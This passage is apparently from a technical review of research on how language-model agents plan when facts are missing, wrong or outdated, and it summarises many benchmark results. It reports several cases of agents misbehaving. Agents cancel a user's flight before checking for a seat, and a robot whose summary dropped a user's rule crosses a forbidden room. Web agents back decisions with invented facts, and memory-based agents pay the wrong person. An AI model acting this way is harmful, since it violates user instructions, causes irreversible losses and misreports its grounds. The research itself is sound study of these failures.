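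Salle and colleagues argue that frequent summaries did little harm because the agents could read their files again. But some rules existed only in the conversation. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions between programmers and software agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

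Saving the full history to a file did not raise scores, even though each summary included the file's location. The file would also be an unreliable safeguard for rules, because an agent has little reason to look for a rule that is no longer in its context.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to room C, and its user has told it not to enter room B until the paint on the floor dries. If a summary omits that the direct door to C is locked, the robot finds out by trying the handle. If the summary omits the instruction about the paint, the robot carries the parcel through B to C. A test that checks only where the parcel ends up would count this as a success.

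## Planning when facts are missing

A planner that lacks a fact can look or ask for it, assume an answer and replan if it proves wrong, or decline to act. The right choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be true, how much damage or delay a failed attempt would cause, and how much time or effort a check would take.

### When to check, assume or decline

In the parcel example, let p again be the probability that the direct door is open, and count all costs in moves. Radioing the caretaker to ask about the door costs k. If the robot tries the door and finds it locked, it wastes one move and may suffer some further loss f, such as the delay after an alarm. The average costs are

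```
go through B without asking:     2
try the direct door:             3 − 2p + (1 − p)f
ask, then take the best route:   k + 2 − p
```

On average, asking takes fewer moves than the detour when k is less than p, and fewer than trying the door when k is less than (1 − p)(1 + f). The table shows the averages when a radio call counts as 0.2 moves.

| Situation | Ask first | Try the direct door | Go through B |
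|---|---|---|---|
| Door open half the time, no alarm | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Door open nine times in ten, no alarm | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Door open nine times in ten, alarm costs five moves | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Declining is best when every available plan is worth less than doing nothing. Suppose room B is closed, nobody answers the radio, the delivery is worth ten moves, and setting off the alarm is as bad as using 30 moves. Trying the door takes one move, so the robot gains nine moves if the door is open and loses 31 if it is locked. It should try only if p, the probability that the door is open, is above 31/40, or about 78 percent. Otherwise it should leave the parcel where it is and report what it needs to know.

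These calculations help a robot only if it knows the door might be locked. If its description never mentions locks, the robot will plan as if p were 1.

### Unstated facts count as false

A planner needs to distinguish between facts known to be true, facts known to be false and unknown facts. PDDL's closed-world assumption merges the last two groups by treating every unlisted fact as false. If a PDDL file lists no door between two rooms, someone may have checked and found a wall, or nobody may have checked.

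This causes an immediate problem in Coin Collector, where the model doesn't know how the nine rooms connect. A file that lists only the facts in the task description contains no route to the coin, so the solver finds no plan. The formalizer, the model that writes the file, can set a nearer goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and add connections as it discovers them. It can also write its guesses into the file. Suppose the robot is in room_8 and has seen room_5 to the east, and the model has read that room_3 lies to the west 83 percent of the time. A file with both connections could look like this:

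```
(:init (at room_8)
       (connected room_8 room_5 east)    ; observed
       (connected room_8 room_3 west))   ; assumed
```

The solver ignores the comments after the semicolons, so it relies on the guess as much as on the observation. Some formal planners can represent uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues note that these planners need complete models specified by hand.

### What caution and assumption cost

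Huang and colleagues told models either to plan conservatively, using only known facts, or to plan aggressively, filling gaps with assumptions. Their experiments therefore show how well each strategy works, but not whether a model would choose well between them. They tested each strategy both with the model writing the actions itself and with the model writing PDDL for a solver.

The researchers used 100 Coin Collector problems with 8 to 11 hidden connections each. An agent could make one more attempt than there were hidden connections, and an attempt ended when the agent reached the goal or the simulator rejected an action. The table shows the results when the models wrote the actions themselves.

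| Model and strategy | Solved (%) | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, conservative | 100 | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive | 99 | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive with statistics | 100 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, conservative | 100 | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, aggressive | 99 | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, aggressive with statistics | 100 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
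| Qwen3.8-27B, conservative | 100 | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive | 100 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive with statistics | 100 | 1.62 | 2.62 |

The similar success rates are weak evidence of which strategy is better, because these problems are easy to solve eventually. A simple search program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room also solved all 100. The strategies differ in how many model calls they make and how often they fail along the way. With accurate statistics about the floor plans, aggressive planners made 41 to 43 percent fewer model calls than conservative ones but failed about one and a half times per problem. Without statistics, they made only 3 to 19 percent fewer calls and failed about three times per problem.

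These figures imply that, with statistics, the aggressive planner is better overall only if a failed attempt is less bad than making 1.1 to 1.4 model calls, depending on the model. Without statistics, the limit is between 0.05 and 0.32 calls. In the simulator, a rejected action leaves the world unchanged, so a failure does no damage. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning for tasks such as browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and conservative planning for tasks such as running a laboratory protocol.

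The saving of about 40 percent combines the effects of aggressive planning and of the statistics, because the conservative agents never received the statistics. Giving the statistics to aggressive planners reduced their calls by 27 to 40 percent. A conservative agent might also save calls by using the statistics to decide which room to explore first, without building a whole plan on them, but the researchers left that for later work.

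Assuming missing facts also works only if the agent finds out when an assumption is wrong. In Coin Collector, the simulator follows the direction of a move and ignores the room named in the plan. In 20 percent of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one the model expected, and the plan continued. Almost all of these rounds ended in a rejected action, so the agents discovered the mistake only after further moves.

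The household tasks had five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers, and 15 objects, such as slippers that belonged in a hall cabinet. The models did not know how the rooms connected or where anything was, and they received no statistics, but common sense could suggest where to look. DeepSeek and Qwen each attempted 100 tasks. When they planned aggressively, DeepSeek made 33 percent fewer calls and Qwen 38 percent fewer than when they planned conservatively. However, both failed about 2.7 times per task with aggressive planning, compared with 1.33 times for DeepSeek and 0.14 times for Qwen with conservative planning. Gemini attempted only ten tasks with each method, too few to show a reliable difference.

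Having the models write PDDL worked much less well in the household. DeepSeek solved 75 percent of the tasks with the aggressive version and 63 percent with the conservative one, while Qwen solved 26 and 30 percent respectively. Conservative DeepSeek also failed more often, 11.6 times per task compared with 10.7 for the aggressive version. Even in Coin Collector, conservative DeepSeek failed 1.59 times per problem when it wrote PDDL, and 1.52 of those failures occurred because its file gave the wrong location for the agent, usually the agent's starting location.

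Huang and colleagues got fairly good results from a compromise in which agents started aggressively and became conservative after a certain number of failures. In Coin Collector with statistics, this cut the planners' failed attempts by about 30 percent and added 0.2 to 0.4 calls per problem.

### Treating 83 percent as certain

Huang and colleagues also report that models treat the statistics they receive nearly as facts. They base this on the PDDL files of the aggressive formalizers, which often contained connections from the statistics that the agent had not observed. Still, the models included connections with a high percentage much more often than those with a low one.

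Much of this behaviour follows from the task. The instructions told the model to fill in what was missing, and an ordinary PDDL fact cannot include a percentage. If the model has to write down one map, it makes sense to include a connection that exists 83 percent of the time, so its inclusion doesn't show that the model considers the connection certain.

More worryingly, when Gemini had the statistics, its attempts more often failed because they contradicted connections it had already read about or observed (0.79 times per problem, compared with 0.47 without statistics). It sometimes wrote a likely connection into the file after observing that the connection did not exist. The other two models showed no increase in failures from such contradictions.

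The statistics also did some harm when the description was complete, which made them irrelevant. Over three runs, DeepSeek's aggressive formalizer solved 297 of 300 fully described problems without statistics and 284 with them. Huang and colleagues classified the errors in one of these runs, and five of the six failures with statistics contradicted a connection stated in the description. Gemini solved 98 of 100 problems without statistics and 91 with them, with six such contradictions. The models thus sometimes used a general statistic instead of a specific fact in the same prompt.

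The statistics matched the test problems, so the study did not measure the danger of inaccurate ones. That danger is inferred from how the models used accurate statistics.

### Choosing the question that settles the plan

An agent that decides to ask must also choose a useful question. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with 7,500 Blocksworld problems. They constructed a missing fact as follows:

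1. Search backward from the goal for partial descriptions of the starting position that allow only one shortest plan, whatever the unstated facts turn out to be.
2. Remove one fact from such a description.
3. Check that the shortest plan now depends on something unknown, and that the answer to a single question would settle it.

In one example with four blocks, the description omits whether block d is on block b, and the shortest plan depends on the answer. If d were known not to be on b, some other facts would still be unknown, but they would no longer affect the shortest plan, so the right choice would be "No questions needed". A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what to do, which is the same logic as in the earlier definition of irrelevance.

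On average, the models chose from 46 possible questions, and random guessing would take 18.5 tries to find a right one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose correctly in 47 percent of the problems, o1-preview in 42 percent and GPT-4o in 24 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 8 percent when it answered directly and 34 percent when prompted to reason first. The same four models scored 85 to 91 percent on school mathematics problems with one missing number, which involve far fewer possible questions.

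Difficulty with planning explains only part of this. Gemini's accuracy at choosing the question rose from 47 to 54 percent when counting only the problems whose completed versions it could solve. However, any valid plan solved a completed version, while the right question depends on the *shortest* plan, which is harder to find. Li and colleagues chose the shortest plan because the goal can be reached from every Blocksworld position, so a planner willing to make a few extra moves would not need to ask anything.

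In another test, the models could answer "not sure" instead of giving a plan. About 42 percent of the problems lacked a necessary fact, but without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o chose "not sure" in only 1.4, 4.6 and 0.7 percent of cases, respectively. The ability to notice that something was missing also correlated only weakly (0.11) with the ability to identify what it was.

These experiments ended in March 2025, and the leading models have since become much better planners. Newer models would probably choose better questions too, but this ability may have improved less than planning. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, success at solving complete planning problems correlated only moderately with success at choosing the right question (0.40).

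### Looking before acting

Agents that can look up a fact do not always do so. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents separate tools for inspecting the world and for changing it. An action that was impossible in the current state ended the attempt. The agents had enough tool calls to read the task and inspect the state before every step of the shortest plan, with at least two calls left over, but they were not told the limit.

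The best system solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it was given the full description and wrote a complete plan. When agents had to work through tools, none solved more than 40 percent. The extra failures came from how the agents worked, since an agent could have used its tools to read the full description, then written and carried out the same plan. The agents acted far more often than they inspected the state, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. Some of the models were older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents may inspect more.

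A prompt can make an agent check for missing facts before it plans. InfoSeeker, the method that Fang and Ke tested in worlds with misleading commands and labels, has a model plan some actions purely to gather information, summarize what they reveal and only then plan the task. In one test, the agent must rearrange coloured blocks without knowing whether its inventory, which holds at most one block, is empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and a single stack to build, InfoSeeker succeeded in 62 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the best of four other methods. With those other methods, telling the model about the uncertainty raised the best result only to 28 percent.

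InfoSeeker lost its advantage when there were several stacks. It succeeded in 34 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the best other method. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 26 percent and the best other method in 50 percent. The longer plans were probably hard enough that checking the inventory solved only a small part of the problem.

The result with one stack also depends on the limit of 100 actions. When the limit was one minute instead, InfoSeeker succeeded 98 percent of the time and the best other method 62 percent. That other method had never succeeded within 100 actions, so some agents that don't look first can still recover by trial and error if failures are harmless and they have enough attempts. The 74-percentage-point gain that Fang and Ke highlight comes from the robot arm that misses every commanded position, so it measures recovery from a wrong assumption about what actions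 do, not from a missing fact.

In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model searched a robot's scene graph for the objects in a request and asked a question only if the graph did not settle what to do. For example, if the user asks for "the cup" and the graph contains two, the model has to find out which one the user means. In tasks with several robots, the model could also ask another robot that might see an object hidden from the first. Compared with earlier methods, this raised success rates by at least 4 percent for a single robot and at least 15 percent for several robots. Success required completing the task, so a useless question could not raise the rate.

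### Questions that go wrong

Agents that do ask questions often ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions and lets them question a simulated user who can supply all the missing information. The agents still performed worse than they did with complete instructions. In trials where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions 38 percent of the time, and the Gemini models asked for too little 31 percent of the time. The most common fault was combining several questions into one.

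Across all models, agents asked too little in 26 percent of the trials with questions. Among those trials where the agent failed the task, the share was 48 percent. Asking too little may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also have made agents more likely both to ask too little and to fail.

An agent that plans its questions may not ask them all. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that wrote database queries first explored the data and made a ranked list of questions for the user. Their questions were better chosen, but they consistently asked fewer than they had planned. After getting a few answers or exploring further, they often wrote the query without resolving the remaining questions or deciding that those questions no longer mattered.

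### Declining to plan

If an agent can't find a necessary fact and can't safely assume it, it should decline the task. The Agent Planning Benchmark, a collection of tool-use problems by Sun and colleagues, tests this with 400 unsolvable cases made from 100 problems. Some cases have contradictory requirements, and others lack necessary information or a necessary tool. The table shows how often six of the twelve models refused, in percent.

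| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72 | 11 | 7 |

All twelve models refused less often when information was missing than when requirements contradicted each other. A model can see a contradiction in the text, but it can notice a missing fact only by working out what the plan would need. When information was missing, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro refused about equally often, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro refused considerably more often than either, so newer models were not always better at this.

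Refusal rate is a flawed measure of judgment because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent, and a plan that began by asking the user for the missing fact might be more useful than a refusal. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act on one and wrong to act on the other. In one type of pair, the second request lacks a necessary parameter. Asking for clarification counts as a correct way to abstain, and a model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly.

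An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability q succeeds on a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. These averages cover eight reasons to abstain, including failed tools and conflicting evidence, so they don't measure the response to missing facts alone. Models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at abstaining.

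In formal planning tasks, too little caution seems to be a bigger problem than too much. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognized fewer than 10 percent of the unsolvable tasks and almost never declared a solvable task impossible. The unsolvable tasks were impossible even with complete information, so the result concerns a model's willingness to decline a task more than its ability to notice missing information.

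An agent can also decline too late. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight, then found that no suitable seat was available and reported that they could not complete the booking. This left the user with no flight, although the agents could have checked for a seat before cancelling.

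## Planning on false, outdated or unrepresentative facts

A false statement can mislead even a planner that asks about missing facts. If the parcel robot reads "The door from A to C is open" when the door is closed, it has no reason to radio the caretaker. Whether it recovers depends on what evidence of the error it encounters and whether it uses that evidence.

### What can reveal each fault

A false statement may contradict another statement or lead to an action that fails. Either event shows that something is wrong, but not what. If a door won't open, for example, it may be locked or its handle may be stuck.

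An outdated statement may also have a timestamp, which helps only if the planner knows how quickly such facts change. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each hour that someone locks the direct door, and nobody unlocks it. If the door was reported open t hours ago, the probability that it is still open is 0.8^t, which is 51 percent after three hours and 41 percent after four. Since the threshold for trying that door first is one half, the robot should do so if the report is three hours old, but not if it is four hours old.

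An unrepresentative statistic may show none of these signs. In the weekday count, the door was open nine times in ten. That figure contradicts no other fact and may be recent. Finding the door locked wouldn't be surprising either, since the count implies that this happens one time in ten. The planner has to know which days the count covers to see that it doesn't apply on a Sunday.

An agent that treats every statement as certain can't learn from such evidence, because no finite amount of evidence changes a probability of exactly one. A little doubt fixes this. Suppose the robot gives the report 99 to 1 odds of being true, and an unlocked door sticks one time in twenty. A failed attempt multiplies the odds by 0.05, which leaves an 83 percent chance that the door is unlocked, so the robot should try again. A second failure, if independent of the first, lowers the chance to 20 percent, and the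 robot should go through B.

Checking every statement is wasteful. If a description contains fifty statements and each radio call takes 0.2 moves, checking them all takes ten moves, while the detour takes two. By the earlier calculation, asking about a door that is open 99 times in 100 is worthwhile only if the call takes less than 0.01 moves, assuming a failed attempt does no further damage.

### Tools that fail

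The Agent Planning Benchmark includes 300 problems in which a tool has just failed. For each one, Sun and colleagues replaced the output of a required tool with an erroneous one, added a substitute tool, and asked the model for its next action. The table shows the responses of six of the twelve models, in percent.

| Model | Used the substitute | Did something else with another tool | Retried the same tool | Refused or other |
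|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Qwen3-VL-235B used the substitute about as often as the leading models, but it wrote correct whole plans for only 22 percent of the benchmark's ordinary problems, compared with 71 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing a broken tool therefore seems to take much less planning ability than writing a long plan.

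The benchmark always treats the substitute as the best choice, but one retry can be sensible if the fault may be temporary, as with the sticking door. It also supplies a substitute every time and stops after the model's next action, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have finished. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues followed whole tasks, but their main scores combine false output with several other tool faults.

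### A game with changing rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put models in a game where most of what they knew could be wrong or go out of date. The player moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and opens a door before running out of steps. Several things make this difficult:

- The player sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In each game, the chance of misreading a square is somewhere between 0 and 20 percent.
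- Some squares have no fixed content until the player spends energy to measure them.
- "Rule tiles" react in ways the player has to discover. If the player has plenty of energy, a tile has a 50 percent chance of producing a key fragment. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, it becomes a hazard too.
- Every 25 steps, the "weather" may change how reliably moves work and how much energy actions use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player to another square. Hazards also spread.
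- After 100 steps, the player's own abilities change. For example, its moves may fail more often.

The prompt warned the models that observations could be misleading and that the environment could change. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model won at each grid size with all the faults active.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 | Average steps per win, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
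| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

GPT-5.2's fall from 48 to 26 percent is probably real, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty. Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 50 to 38 percent could easily be due to chance. A larger grid is also harder to search even if nothing changes. The main results include no games without faults, so they don't show how many losses the faults caused.

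Some games may have been impossible to win. The default map contains only two key fragments, so the third must come from a rule tile or an unmeasured square. If two rule tiles were the only other source, even a perfect player would fail to get the third fragment in a quarter of games.

Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, won one game in 150. Its action records show that it used most of its energy early by interacting with tiles and rarely spent any on a better view. This left it low on energy, which makes moves fail more often and stops rule tiles from producing keys.

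The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring at the start and very little afterwards. That would work in a fixed world, but here the weather could change after 25 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that some agents held on to early guesses about the hidden rules and did not adjust after a change. Limited memory may have been part of the difficulty. The agents received only a short record of recent actions and events and could output only their next action, so they could not keep a map or a list of what they had learned.

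GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early and averaged the fewest steps per win. However, this average excludes lost games, so a model that won only easy games would also look efficient.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested some of the faults separately. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with a moderate rate of misread squares. The researchers suggest that disruption can help a player explore. But each win rate comes from only five games. A player with an even chance of winning each game would win at least four or at most one in 38 percent of five-game tests, so most of the peaks and dips in these rates could be chance.

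### Old results and overturned memories

An agent can use timestamps to judge whether an earlier result is still usable. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The subjects ranged from published regulations, which rarely change, to stock prices, which can change within seconds. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question.

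At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which these judges clearly agreed. The score is the average of two rates: how often a model called the tool when the judges wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always or never called the tool would score 50 percent.

Without timestamps, the models scored close to 50 percent. With timestamps on every message, none scored above 65 percent. Some errors came from relying on old results and others from repeating calls unnecessarily. People found these cases clear, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores. But the test measures whether models match people's expectations about change, not whether the information had actually changed.

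*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines memories that a later remark overturns without mentioning them. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. Conversations about other subjects surround these remarks, bringing the total to as many as 150,000 tokens. Each of the 400 scenarios comes with three requests. For the cyclist, one asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact and asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last simply asks for a commuting plan for the week.

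In some scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, the model must infer that a change in one fact affects another. The table shows the percentage of responses that accounted for the change.

| Model | Type of change | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request |
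|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Related fact | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same fact | 76 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Related fact | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Same fact | 35 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Related fact | 9 | 2 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall average, 55.2 percent. It could usually identify an outdated fact when asked about it, but it accepted the same fact in most requests that assumed it was still true.

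Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, the model should conclude that a user no longer lives in Portland because the user found a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, but the user could be travelling. A premise that seems outdated could also reflect a real change, since someone who says they cycle every day may have recovered from a broken leg. Even so, a good assistant would point out the conflict. Doubtful scenarios also can't explain why the same model scored 92 percent on one kind of question and 30 percent on another about the same scenarios.

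Retrieving the newer remark was often not enough either. LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a model, found the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct questions and of those with an outdated premise. Even with this evidence, the model failed 56 percent of the direct questions and 99 percent of those with an outdated premise. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It looked up three entries at that point, and the old memory was among them in 60.5 percent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 percent of these old memories as needing an update.

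Web agents show a similar gap between finding evidence and using it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight models on 750 tasks in the MIRAGE benchmark. Telling the agents how to investigate improved their investigations, but it did not improve their decisions when the evidence they found contradicted first impressions. In 12.6 percent of runs, the agents supported their final decision with invented facts.

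### When nothing announces the change

In STALE, a later remark always reveals the change. Ren and Zhang (2026) removed that clue in *When Nothing Announces the Change*. Their test, StaleWorld, uses simulated apps for payments, contacts, email and music. In one task, an agent has to repay a friend using a phone number. It looks up whose number it is, sends the money and stores the recipient's details. Later, the number passes to someone else, and an agent that relies on its memory pays a stranger. The payment goes through normally, so the agent has no failed action to warn it either.

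An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B attempted each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers changed the record that determined the right answer or recipient, except in a control version. The table shows percentage success rates over the last three attempts for 700 tasks.

| Agent | Nothing changed | Record changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, solves the task again each time | 72.4 | 68.9 |
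| Memory without checks | 83.4 | 18.4 |
| Memory with checks | 80.7 | 70.6 |

The agent with unchecked memory barely recovered. It succeeded 14.7 percent of the time on its first attempt after the change and 20.3 percent on the next two. Across the full set of 787 tasks, there were 1,260 cases where it had stored a right answer that later became wrong, and it gave the old answer again in all of them.

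However, StaleWorld changes the deciding record in every task of the altered version, whereas in practice most records may stay the same. If only a share p of the tasks had changed, the rates in the table imply success rates of 83.4 − 65.0p percent for unchecked memory and 72.4 − 3.5p percent for no memory. Unchecked memory would therefore succeed more often than no memory if fewer than about 18 percent of the tasks had changed, and more often than checked memory if fewer than about 5 percent had changed.

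These limits treat all failures as equally bad. In tasks that required an action, such as a payment or message, the agent with unchecked memory acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change. The agent without memory did so once. Yet the agent with unchecked memory also completed more of these tasks, 43.3 percent compared with 37.1, because its notes helped it finish within the step limit. Comparing success rates alone would therefore favour the agent that acted on the wrong target far more often.

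Before reusing a memory, the checked version reads the records that the memory depended on, such as the current owner of the phone number. On the first attempt after the change, it rejected all 537 outdated memories that had such checks. This perfect detection is less impressive because the researchers wrote the checks by hand for known types of task. Some checks also cover only part of the data to save effort. For a question about the most played song, the program rereads the play counts of only the songs that used to be in the top three, so it can miss a song that jumps to first place from below third.

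Ren and Zhang also simulated 5,000 combinations of question types, rates of change and checking costs. The cost units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Correct answers (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every memory | 87.2 | 4.92 |
| Check the facts behind the answer | 99.97 | 8.00 |
| Check much more than the answer depends on | 100 | 9.60 |
| Solve every question again | 100 | 11.55 |

Checking too much raised costs. On questions about which item ranks highest, it also made the program reject still-valid memories 41.3 percent of the time because something irrelevant had changed.

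The value of even a well-chosen check depends on the question. When the answer depended on a single fact, checking added 1.14 units to the cost and avoided errors in about 16 percent of cases, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about seven units. For totals and other answers that depend on many facts, checking every input costs as much as solving the question again. Checking these answers added 6.58 units for a similar benefit, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than about 40 units.

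### Beliefs an agent can test

An agent can also hold false beliefs about what its actions do. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, the household simulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 stood at a countertop with a mug and tried to cool the mug with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. The simulator returned the message that nothing happened. The agent never recovered and used up its limit of 50 decisions.

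EvoBelief, the system they propose, stores each belief as a rule that an observation can contradict: if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, the agent predicts the result. A wrong prediction, or an unknown that affects the next decision, leads it to propose one or more rules.
2. It tests these rules through later observations or through experiments. The event that suggested a rule doesn't count as evidence for it.
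3. A rule can influence plans only after enough independent support from different episodes, objects and tests.
4. If a counterexample appears, the system narrows the rule to the cases its evidence still supports, or stops using it. It keeps the evidence, so later observations can restore the rule.

The EvoBelief agent used a rule it had learned from cooling bread and lettuce to predict that it would fail to cool a mug while standing at the countertop. It walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66.4 percent of the time with EvoBelief and 42.5 percent with a version that could not act on learned rules. GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.1 percent of the time with EvoBelief and 44.8 percent with the limited version.

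The researchers tested outdated beliefs in MiniGrid, a world of small rooms where the agent must unlock a door and fetch a box. Only the blue key worked for the first 20 episodes, and only the green key worked for the next 20. The agent got no notice of the switch. Two of the three sets of puzzles also had unexpected rules. The table shows Haiku 4.5's success rates before and after the switch, in percent, each based on 60 episodes.

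| Puzzle | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box can be lifted only with the door shut and hands empty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.7 | 95.0 |
| The door needs a second, empty-handed push after unlocking | 1.7 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Easier control puzzle | 48.3 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 |

When the blue key stopped working, the failed attempts led EvoBelief to drop its rule, experiment again and learn the new one. The 61.7 percent figure includes the first episodes, which the agent spent discovering how the world worked, so the rise to 95.0 percent doesn't mean that the switch helped. In the control puzzle, the switch didn't affect the version without learned rules because, like the StaleWorld agent without memory, it had no learned belief that could go out of date.

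Without the experiments, the most important rules never gained enough support, and the success rate stayed at the level of the version without learned rules. The researchers had developed the system on some of the puzzles used to test it, but it also solved 69.6 percent of episodes on new puzzles, compared with 1.3 percent without learned rules.

In MiniGrid, trying the wrong key wastes only a few actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real experiments can be expensive or irreversible and may need risk limits or human approval. In StaleWorld's payment task, for example, sending money to see who receives it would be a poor way to check a phone number. Testing a belief also requires a result that the agent can see and that depends on whether the belief is true.

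### Unrepresentative evidence

Language models can often combine evidence correctly when they know how it arose. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models everything they needed for the calculation: the contents of several urns, the prior probabilities and the colour of a drawn chip. Nine of ten configurations were correct to within rounding. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave initial estimates that were off by a median of 0.17 in log-odds, or about four percentage points when the right answer is 50 percent.

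Real records rarely come with such information, and it can't be worked out from the figures alone. Suppose the direct door is locked 20 percent of the time, but staff are twice as likely to record its state when it is locked. The log will show it locked in 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33 percent, of entries. Adding more entries will tend to bring the share closer to 33 percent, not to the true 20 percent.

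*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this effect in a different setting, the evaluation of AI systems. The researchers made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as other responses. The resulting error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time. Neither the skew nor a correction for it could be verified from the sampled data alone.

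An agent's own decisions can also skew its records. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), which does not involve language models, analyses shops that plan their stock from past sales. Sales can't exceed stock, so the records omit any demand beyond it. Suppose a bakery bakes 50 loaves a day, and customers want 40 on half the days and 80 on the other half. Average demand is 60, but average sales are 45. An agent that treats sales as demand will order too little, and its next batch of records will be skewed in the same way. Unlike the Sunday problem, this one leaves a clue, because the bakery sells out on half its days. Baking 80 loaves a day for a week or two would reveal the true demand, though some bread would go unsold.

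Few studies seem to test directly whether language models notice such problems when they make decisions. Huang and colleagues found that models treat statistics nearly as facts, but the statistics they used were accurate for the test. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. In 800 sessions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read invented results from either a large experiment or a small, less reliable one on how people choose between gambles. The sessions varied the amount of evidence, but not how the experimenters selected it.

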